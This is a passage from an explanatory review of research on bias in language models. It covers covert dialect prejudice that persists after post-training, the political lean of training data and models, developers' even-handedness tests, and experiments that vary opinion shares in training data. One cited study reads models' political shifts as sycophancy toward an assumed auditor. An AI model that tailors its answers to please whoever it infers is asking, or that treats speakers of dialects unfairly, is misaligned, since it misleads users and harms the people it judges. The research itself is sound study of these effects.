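| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.05 | −18 | −10 |

Most of the models linked Straattaal with migrants about as strongly as people did, but expressed much less disapproval of it. Part of that difference arises because the model averages include prompts that told the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker, and in that role the models rated Straattaal above standard Dutch. The regression estimates imply that an average model with no assigned role would rate Straattaal roughly 25 points below standard Dutch, compared with 44 points for people. Open disapproval therefore still seems to be dampened relative to these participants.

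Some versions of the word test named the two language varieties and identified which person had a migration background. This raised the models' scores by an average of 0.36, bringing the larger models close to the maximum of 1, but made no difference to the scores of the 40 people.

### What post-training removes

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the split between overt and covert prejudice to what developers notice. Overt racism is easy to recognise, so corpus filters and human raters remove much of it. Few people recognise contempt for a dialect as racism, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. If this explanation is right, training dampens only the prejudice that people recognise.

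The best direct test is *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Post-training cut the model's agreement with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and negative traits from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in a word test like that of Bai and colleagues, where 50% would be neutral, it raised the share of biased answers from 64.1% to 91.4%.

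So post-training made covert bias worse, which a lack of relevant examples alone would not explain. Sun and colleagues found a likely reason by examining the internal activity of a smaller version of the model. When the prompt was ambiguous, the post-trained model represented "black" and "white" mostly as colours, so what it had learned about avoiding racism probably did not affect its answers. When the researchers replaced its internal activity for these words with activity recorded from the phrase "Race: black and white", biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

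This also weakens the word test as evidence of racial prejudice. A model that treats "black" as a colour may be reproducing the old symbolism of dark and light rather than a view of Black people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained 70B model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time, a lean in the other direction. Bai and colleagues still found some bias with African names, but less than with colour words. The dialect experiments don't have this problem because they use neither colour words nor names.

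Later stages of post-training may leave many associations unchanged. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested the small model OLMo 2 1B at successive stages of post-training, using a benchmark that measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a near-identical alternative. The rate was 59.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after preference optimisation and 59.4% late in reinforcement learning.

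If post-training suppresses only the prejudices that developers look for, open prejudice against less familiar targets should survive. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found such prejudice against speakers of dialects such as Bavarian and Alemannic. They gave ten models either writing samples from two people or just a label, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect", and asked for decisions about the two writers. When the two methods gave significantly different results, the label produced more bias 88% of the time. They point out that safety work tends to focus on racism and sexism and overlook dialect.

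A result on African American English fits less well. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate paired tweets for 12 traits. When the models saw both versions together, naming the dialects increased the bias in two of the three models, even though the dialect's name refers to African Americans. However, the models were rating the tweets rather than their writers, and some of the largest gaps were in sophistication and articulation, ratings that may partly reflect how formal the writing is.

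Kondapally and colleagues also tried supplying the missing examples by training Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the scores it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap narrowed for half the traits. When it compared them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits but widened for eight. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for a model of this size.

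Preference data may also penalise African American English itself. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which stand in for human judges in preference optimisation. These models often scored text in the dialect lower than equivalent text in standard English, and they matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on the dialect.

### Word associations and decisions

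A person can know a stereotype without sharing it, so a word test may measure only whether they know it. Oldenhof and colleagues gave the test to 40 people partly to check this. In 100 of 160 attempts, participants matched every Straattaal word with the migrant name and every standard word with the other name. They had probably noticed the two categories and sorted by them deliberately rather than reacting automatically. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that the test is indirect but not implicit. Linking Straattaal with migrants is also partly accurate, given the variety's origins, and is not in itself an unfavourable attitude.

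The correlations also cast doubt on the idea that models have a hidden attitude beneath the stated one. Their scores on the word test correlated with their explicit ratings of ethnicity at 0.58, so both may draw on the same learned associations. Among people, reaction-time scores and explicit ratings correlated at only 0.19.

Shifts in adjective probabilities may not reflect prejudice. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured these probabilities in ten models that judged possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both raised the probability of negative adjectives, but the shifts were only modestly larger than those from swapping "the person who likes red" for "the person who likes blue". For roommates, Nigerian Pidgin made "loud" and "quiet" more likely by almost the same amount, which looks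 more like a reaction to unfamiliar text than a stereotype.

The best reply to these objections is evidence about models' decisions, such as Hofmann and colleagues' results on jobs and verdicts, because a biased decision can harm someone whether or not the model has anything like an attitude. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a Black and a white candidate and recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Across their decision tasks, a one-point higher score on the word test was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. However, GPT-4 did the word test and the decision task in the same prompt, so its answers to the first may have influenced the second.

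Bui and colleagues tested word associations and decisions separately. GPT-5 mini, given only samples of writing, made the stereotyped choice in about 95% of decisions about education, such as whether to send each writer to a recruiter for psychiatrists or for farmworkers. Their results also show that a model's word associations can differ from its decisions. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly. Most models that leaned clearly one way in the word test linked dialect with unfriendliness, but in the decisions they treated dialect speakers as friendlier.

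Many of these decisions force a choice between two people, which can turn a slight preference into a consistent result, as it did with pronouns and jobs. GPT-4 discriminated less when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. In Kondapally and colleagues' ratings, the average effect in DeepSeek-V3 was 52% larger when the model compared two tweets directly. In the imaginary trials, which involved one defendant at a time, the differences were five to seven percentage points. Ranking job applicants against each other is closer to the forced choice.

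## Political opinions in training text and in the models trained on it

Polling organisations have asked thousands of people the same political questions, so researchers can compare a model's opinions with the public's in detail. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They compared the probabilities that nine models gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups, scoring the match on a scale where 1 is perfect.

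OpenAI's base model davinci matched the opinions of very conservative people (0.772) and liberals (0.774) almost equally well. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-003 with human feedback, and that model matched both groups less well, especially very conservative people (0.661, compared with 0.721 for liberals). On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99% of the probability to one answer, typically the most common one among liberals and moderates. On religion, it was still closer to conservatives.

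These results compare models with people, so they cannot show whether post-training created the lean or brought out one already present in the training text, which OpenAI has not published.

### Which way the training text leans

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training text of three open models: OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. They chose models whose datasets barely overlap, so that a pattern common to all three would not come from the same documents. Only OLMo 3 has public data for every stage they studied.

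The study drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from the largest dataset and 200,000 from most of the others, leaving out code and mathematics, and then removed text that was not in English. The preference data for OLMo 3 was small enough to use whole. Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered centrist articles as well as text unrelated to politics, such as recipes and football reports. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left- or right-leaning, the study used the left or right label. If one label was left and the other right, it used Gemma's.

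| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3 pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (last part of OLMo 3 pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2 pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
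| OLMo 3 preference optimisation (DPO) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

About 2.5% of post-training documents are political, compared with 5.4% of pretraining documents, but the political text in post-training data is more one-sided. From Dolma 3 to the SFT data, the share of left-leaning documents falls by about two-fifths, while the share of right-leaning documents falls by five-sixths. As a result, left-leaning documents rise from 64% to 86% of those that take a side.

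The selection of post-training data, which need not be deliberate, therefore exaggerates the lean of the pretraining text before the model is trained on it. Topic keywords in the SFT data include "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respectful", which suggests that some of the left-leaning documents teach the model to refuse hostile requests and do not argue about tax or welfare. The DPO figure is harder to interpret because a count of left-leaning documents does not show whether the preferred or the rejected answers lean left.

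The labelling models missed left-leaning text more often than right-leaning text. On news articles rated by human annotators, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On web documents, the figures were 89% and 81%. The true left lean may therefore be stronger than the table shows. This gap would also arise if the models' neutral point were somewhat left of centre, though Ceron and colleagues did not test this.

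Errors on neutral text could instead inflate the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, because well over nine in ten documents are neutral. If the labelling models wrongly marked 1% of the neutral SFT documents as left-leaning, those documents would make up about two-fifths of the left-leaning total. Removing them would lower the ratio to about 3.6, still higher than in any of the pretraining datasets.

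Ceron and colleagues matched documents in Dolma 3 to a list of 94 popular US news outlets and found that 84.6% of the matched documents came from outlets that lean left. This is weaker evidence of a left lean than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets lean left. If the corpus drew equally on all 94, the share would still be 79%.

### Whether the models follow the data

Ceron and colleagues then measured the models' opinions with 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One was a proposal for free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six wordings, including a negated one, and combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, which gave 2,160 answers per statement from each model.

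Each statement belongs to one or more of eight policy issues, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictive migration policy. A model's stance on issue p is

stance(p) = (1/n) Σ aⱼrⱼ,

where n is the number of statements on the issue and rⱼ runs from −1 (the model always disagrees with statement j) to 1 (it always agrees). The factor aⱼ is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the issue, and −1 if it means opposing it. A model that agreed with the childcare proposal in 80% of its answers and disagreed in 20% would get 0.6 for that statement, which counts toward support for the welfare state.

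Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each training document supported or opposed each issue. A dataset's stance on an issue is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O is the number of opposing documents. A dataset with 75 documents for an issue and 25 against it scores 0.5.

Both the models and the training data mostly took the left-wing side. Ceron and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.88 between data and model stances across seven pairings of a model with a dataset. Five pairings involve OLMo 3, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and The Pile. The confidence interval for the Pythia result runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so it is compatible with no correlation. Pythia is a base model and often failed to give a valid answer.

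A high correlation cannot show amplification, because it measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their size. The invented figures below give the stances of a corpus and three possible models on four issues.

| Issue | Corpus | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded welfare state | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
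| Restrictive migration policy | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Correlation with the corpus | | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Model A doubles every stance in the corpus and Model B halves every one, yet both correlate with it perfectly. Model C leans left by the same amount on every issue, so its stances don't reflect which issues the corpus is most strongly slanted on. Its correlation with the corpus is still 0.95, because support is the left-wing position on the first two issues and the right-wing position on the other two. The eight issues in Ceron et al. are split four and four in the same way, so a general left lean in both data and model would produce much of the correlation by itself.

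The political stances of the four pretraining datasets also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2's stances would probably have matched Dolma 3's nearly as well as those of its own training data.

Comparing the sizes of the stances would also not show whether training amplifies or dampens them. A dataset's score is based on counts of documents by different writers, while a model's score measures how consistently one system gives the same answer. Base models also follow instructions poorly and answer erratically, which pulls their scores toward zero. If a model's score moves further from zero after supervised fine-tuning, the model may hold the opinion more strongly or may just be better at answering questions.

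Comparisons between datasets avoid this problem, because the same method scores all of them. Political stances are significantly stronger in the SFT data than in the pooled pretraining data on five of the eight issues: welfare, foreign policy, the environment, migration, and civil rights and equality. In the DPO data, they are significantly stronger than in the pretraining data on three.

OLMo 3's base model already leans the same way as its later versions. This seems to conflict with the older finding that base models match conservatives about as well as liberals, but that finding is based on a different measure. On that measure, a model that spreads its probability over all the answers will match most groups moderately well, even if it leans slightly.

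Ceron and colleagues did not change any training data, so their results cannot show that the text caused the opinions. Testing that would require training models on different proportions of an opinion and comparing the opinions they express. The study also covered only English text, and it asked models about European policies while its labelling instructions described left and right in terms of US parties.

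### A political lean from training on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models, which score text in place of human judges, for political bias. They used 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The models were trained on human preferences, so the raters' politics could be the reason.

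To remove the raters' influence, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four datasets, including school science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the political content they found, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. The new models still favoured the left in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

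Style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements with those words. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for one dataset, which consisted of basic facts written by language models, but not for the other three.

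The left lean also varied by topic. It was strongest on labour unions. On taxation and the death penalty, the models trained on facts preferred the right-leaning statements. Scientific evidence might explain a preference for the left-leaning view on climate change, but it is harder to see how learning school science would make a model favour unions.

Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause. One possibility is Pythia's pretraining text, The Pile, which has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues measured. If reliable-sounding writing in The Pile also tends to lean left, training for truth could strengthen both traits. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, gave the left-leaning ones a more factual tone.

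Whatever the cause, the experiment weakens the idea that a left-leaning assistant must have learned from left-leaning raters, because a developer could reward only accuracy and still favour one side. Fulay and colleagues did not train an assistant with their reward models, so it is unknown how much of the lean would reach its answers.

### Developers' attempts to remove the lean

AI companies now measure political slant in their own models and train against it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the tested model's own or covering only one side.

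The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Charged liberal questions pulled the models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political answers could still be biased.

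The method in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests, for example for an essay defending the Democrats' approach to healthcare and another defending the Republicans'. A model is even-handed if it helps equally well with both. The company published the results while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. On 1,350 pairs, the scores were:

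| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the test. GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a neutral, helpful-looking reply that did not do what the user had asked. The Claude models ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, which may account for some of GPT-5's lower score.

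Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models to show traits such as answering so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal. Newer models are more even-handed, even without standing instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports an even-handedness score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user.

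A model that wrote equally good essays for both parties would score 100% on even-handedness, even if it sided with one of them whenever it had to choose. These tests therefore show that developers have dampened the political opinions models volunteer, but not whether the models still prefer one side. Such a preference could remain, just as prejudice against African American English remained in models that spoke well of African Americans.

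### Independent tests

Most outside tests still find that models lean left by American standards. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated models' answers to political questions from Reddit users. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, although which group approved more varied by issue. In the role-playing scenarios of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −8, but its answers varied so much that the difference from zero was not statistically significant. Other evaluations find that Grok also leans left, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026).

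A model's apparent political leaning also depends on the country used for comparison, since a position that is left of centre in the United States can be ordinary in Sweden. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models were made to write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues before Sweden's 2026 election. The models mostly ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, mainly on migration, crime and gender.

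*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) challenges the usual reading of such tests. Six models leaned left by default on three questionnaires. When the person asking was described as a conservative Republican, their answers moved right, and movement to the right was eight times as large as movement to the left. The paper interprets the default lean as sycophancy toward an auditor presumed to be liberal. A simpler explanation for at least part of the asymmetry is that a model that already answers like a Democrat has much more room to move right than left.

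The effect is much smaller in real conversations. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a study in which 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the 2026 midterm elections. When memory of past conversations was on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright.

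The results are very different when models are forced to choose a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on a test by the design studio Convovo, which told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That may well be true, and it would fit the audit of real accounts, where ChatGPT almost never named anyone. The forced choice may also have exaggerated a slight preference. Both models searched the web before answering, and Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, so some of its choices may have come from the pages it found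 rather than from its training.

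## What happens when the share of an opinion is set by experiment

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether the opinions in post-training text cause the model's opinions. They trained models on different mixtures of two groups' answers to the same questions and recorded how the models' answers changed with the mixture.

### Eleven mixtures of two groups' answers

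The questions come from OpinionQA, the set of Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues assembled. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They treated a group's most common answer as its opinion and kept only the questions on which the two groups' opinions fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

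The researchers used half of these questions for training, each in 25 rewordings, so the party corpus had 2,500 examples. A share p of the examples had the first group's answer, and the rest had the second group's. For each pair of groups, the researchers made 11 corpora, from p = 0 to p = 1 in steps of 0.1, which differed only in their answers.

The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Before the experiment's training, they chose the first option listed, regardless of its content, on about 95% or more of the questions, so they had no measurable opinions.

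Each model went through five separate training paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and training favours those that receive more reward than the rest. Every stage before the last used a balanced corpus, so only the last stage introduced the imbalance.

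The agreement score compares the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's answer, n₁, with the number on which it gives the second group's, n₂:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

Amplification is how far agreement moves past the corpus share, p, in the direction of the majority answer. It equals agreement − p if p is above 0.5, and p − agreement if p is below 0.5. For example, after SFT on a corpus in which 60% of the answers were Democratic, Llama gave the Democratic answer to about 72 of the 100 party questions covered in training and the Republican answer to about 28. Its agreement score was 0.72, so it amplified the Democratic majority by 12 percentage points.

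### Questions in the training data and new questions

The table shows amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unequal mixtures from 10% to 90%. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
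| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |

On the covered questions, every path amplified the majority on average, as did 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups. The exception was Qwen on education after SFT, then GRPO, then DPO. The two paths that ended in GRPO amplified it least.

Training also changed answers to questions outside the corpus, but by less. Agreement on these questions rose with p mainly between 0.3 and 0.7, then levelled off. A model trained almost entirely on Democratic answers therefore gave the Democratic answer to new questions more often than it did before training. The Democratic share of its answers was still much lower than in the corpus, which counts as dampening.

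The results on new questions are probably the better guide to ordinary assistants. Only about 2.5% of the post-training documents that Ceron and colleagues examined were political, so a user's question about rent control, for example, will rarely have a close match among them. Amplification on the covered questions did persist when Liu and colleagues diluted their party corpus with up to five times as many exam questions, but even at the greatest dilution about a sixth of the examples were about opinions.

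### Opinions or option numbers

The models answered by choosing a number, which makes the results much harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues listed the same options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too, so a model trained on mostly Democratic answers tended to give more Republican ones. Much of what it had learned was evidently which number to choose for a question, not which opinion to hold.

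Something similar may explain part of the shift on new questions. In the religion corpus, the evangelical answer had the higher number on 67% of the covered questions, so a general habit of choosing high numbers would look like agreement with evangelicals. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of the mixture, slightly after SFT alone and strongly after most of the longer training paths. Ordinary tuned versions of the three models, which had none of this training, were also sensitive to format and changed about half their answers when the order of the options was reversed.

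The results would be more convincing if they also held for written answers. The models are small, and each experiment mixes only two opinions, while a real corpus may contain a dozen on the same subject. Using one answer for each group hides how much the groups overlap. On many of the party questions, Democrats and Republicans answered in similar proportions, and only their most common answers differed.

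The amplification occurred in several training setups, including runs with three different random seeds and runs that started from tuned models. It was stronger when the researchers adjusted all the weights of a smaller Qwen model instead of training a small add-on.

### Why imitation appears to exaggerate

If Democratic answers made up 60% of the corpus, a model that imitated its training data perfectly would give them a probability of 60%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead amplified majorities by an average of 15 percentage points.

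The likely reason is that the researchers recorded only the option with the highest probability when they scored the answers. A model that gave the Democratic answer 60% on every question would get an agreement score of 1, even though its probabilities matched the corpus exactly. The same effect made photo-labelling software exaggerate the share of women among cooks.

The actual score was 0.72, not 1, and chance in the labels could account for part of the difference. Suppose each of the 25 versions of a question had a 60% chance of carrying the Democratic answer. A typical question would have about 15 Democratic labels, but some would have fewer than 13, making the Republican answer more common. Democratic labels would be in the majority on 85% of the questions, so a model that learned each question's split perfectly would score 0.85. Over the eight unequal mixtures, its average amplification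 would be about 21 points, which is more than SFT produced. The scoring rule could therefore account for all of SFT's amplification.

The models' confidence supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability. After SFT on a balanced corpus, confidence was below 0.25. An even split between two opposed answers would give 0 on a question with two options and 0.5 on one with four. If all 25 versions of a question had the same answer, the model could have learned to give it with confidence near 1, as it did when the corpus contained only one group's opinions.

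Liu and colleagues reject this explanation because amplification persisted when they used the models' full probabilities. Their second score measures whether those probabilities are closer to the first group's survey answers or the second's. It does not compare them with the corpus share, though, and it can report amplification where there is none. Take a question with two options, where 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first. The corpus represents the Democrats by the first option and the Republicans by the second. After training on a 60% Democratic corpus, a perfectly proportional model gives the first option 60%. That is 5 points from the Democrats and 15 from the Republicans, who are themselves only 10 points apart. The formula is

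0.5 + (15 − 5) / (2 × 10) = 1,

which counts as complete agreement with Democrats. If 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans chose the first option, the same model would score 0.67. It would score 0.6, the true corpus share, only if each group were unanimous.

Even on this score, amplification was lower for every path, and it fell most for SFT.

The researchers also tested the models on reworded questions taken directly from the training corpus, and amplification persisted, so it does not occur only with new wording. But the 25 versions of a question mean nearly the same thing, so a model trained on conflicting answers to them would still spread its probability over both answers, and the scoring rule would still pick the more probable one. A direct test would compare the average probability of the Democratic answer with p.

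The exaggeration still matters to users of any product that always gives the likeliest answer.

### Training methods with no proportional target

DPO and GRPO are different, because even a model that fit their objectives perfectly would not reproduce the corpus share.

Suppose the Democratic answer is the preferred one in a share p of the DPO pairs for a question. From the DPO loss, it follows that the ideal odds of the Democratic answer are

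new odds = old odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1, so the exponent is 10. For a model that starts out evenly divided, a 60% majority in the pairs gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The ideal result is a probability of 98%. Training may stop before it gets there, but it is heading for near-unanimity.

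The optimal behavior under GRPO is even more extreme, because always giving the majority's answer earns the most reward on average. For each question, the model wrote eight answers and the training procedure drew one target, which was the first group's answer with probability p. Answers that chose the target option earned a reward between 0.7 and 1, and the others earned nothing. The researchers also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model, so nothing in the objective discouraged the model from dropping the minority answer.

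GRPO amplified less than DPO, probably because the eight answers it compares often differed little. It compares each answer with the average of the eight, so if all eight are the same, the weights do not change. Liu and colleagues suggest that when GRPO followed DPO, the answers differed little because DPO had already made the model confident. After DPO and then GRPO, confidence stayed above 0.85 for every mixture.

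The small amplification on this path is therefore weak evidence that the method is faithful. Llama's scores on religion look more like those of a model that moved toward an extreme and stopped early. The model still had an evangelical agreement score of 0.15 when the last corpus contained no evangelical answers, and its score was 0.75 when 80% of the answers were evangelical.

### Answering after reasoning

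In another version of the experiment, the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote a short argument for whichever answer the example contained. During GRPO, the models wrote their own arguments.

When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with an opinion on the covered questions rose almost linearly with its share of the corpus. They mostly no longer exaggerated the mixture, and the two training paths that ended in DPO slightly dampened it. On new questions, the mixture affected reasoned answers less than direct ones.

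Judging by their confidence scores, the models were almost certain of their answers after reasoning, even when the corpus was evenly split. They sided firmly with one group on each question, though not always the same group. This suggests that thinking before answering does not make a model more balanced.

A possible explanation is that the reasoning introduces variety before the model gives an answer. The models always wrote the most likely next word, but the most likely opening of an argument may not lead to the most likely conclusion. An argument about gun laws that begins with personal safety could support either side, and small differences between questions might decide which. The written argument then determines the answer. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and the experiment would be worth repeating with reasoning that the models learned by solving problems instead of from ready-made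 justifications.

### Removing a preference once a model has it

A developer who finds that a model favours one group might try to correct it with balanced data. Liu and colleagues tested this on 11 versions of Llama, whose Democratic agreement scores after SFT ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

A second round of SFT brought every version to equal agreement with the two parties, however one-sided it had been before. The share of Democratic answers needed in the new data was always between 40% and 60%. SFT trains a model to imitate a fixed set of answers, so the proportions in the new set replace the old ones.

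DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started. The formula for DPO's ideal odds explains this, because p/(1 − p) equals 1 for a balanced corpus, which leaves the odds unchanged. Under the formula, a model that favours one answer 99 to 1 reaches even odds when 61% of the pairs favour the other answer. The most one-sided models in the experiment also needed a clear majority of opposing opinions.

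Paths with both DPO and GRPO were the least reliable. When GRPO came last, no mixture in the final stage restored equal agreement for four of the 11 Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions. This path amplified least and was also the worst at removing an existing preference, which again suggests that its last stage changes little.

A preference can also remain in the weights after a model's answers have reversed. The researchers took models that SFT had made Republican and later training had made Democratic, then undid half of the change that the last stage had made to the weights. This flipped 94% of the Democratic answers on covered questions back to Republican ones when the last stage was DPO, and 38% when it was a second round of SFT. In models that had been Republican throughout, almost no answers flipped the other way. This resembles the covert prejudice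 that survived post-training in the dialect experiments, except that here the researchers know where the older attitude came from.

### Why ordinary preference data change little

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked attitudes through more realistic post-training. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights at regular points during training, using 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

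Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set the models' stances early. The researchers used two public datasets that were not designed to teach opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with chatbots, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers written by a language model, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only one point but the supportive share by 15.

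The researchers then trained these models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, PPO (an older reinforcement learning method) and SimPO (a similar method to DPO that does not use the earlier model as a reference). They report little or no change in stance. Most of the results support this, but SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support on climate change by 27 points.

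The general stability seems to come from the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets usually took the same stance and differed in style, tone or length. For example, when a rater chooses the clearer of two neutral answers about abortion, that choice doesn't train the model to stop being neutral.

To check this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked either all the supporting answers or all the opposing answers as preferred. When support was preferred, DPO now raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points, and SimPO raised it by 15. When opposition was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, because the model had rarely opposed immigration after SFT. PPO changed almost nothing, probably because it penalises departures from the SFT model,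 and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

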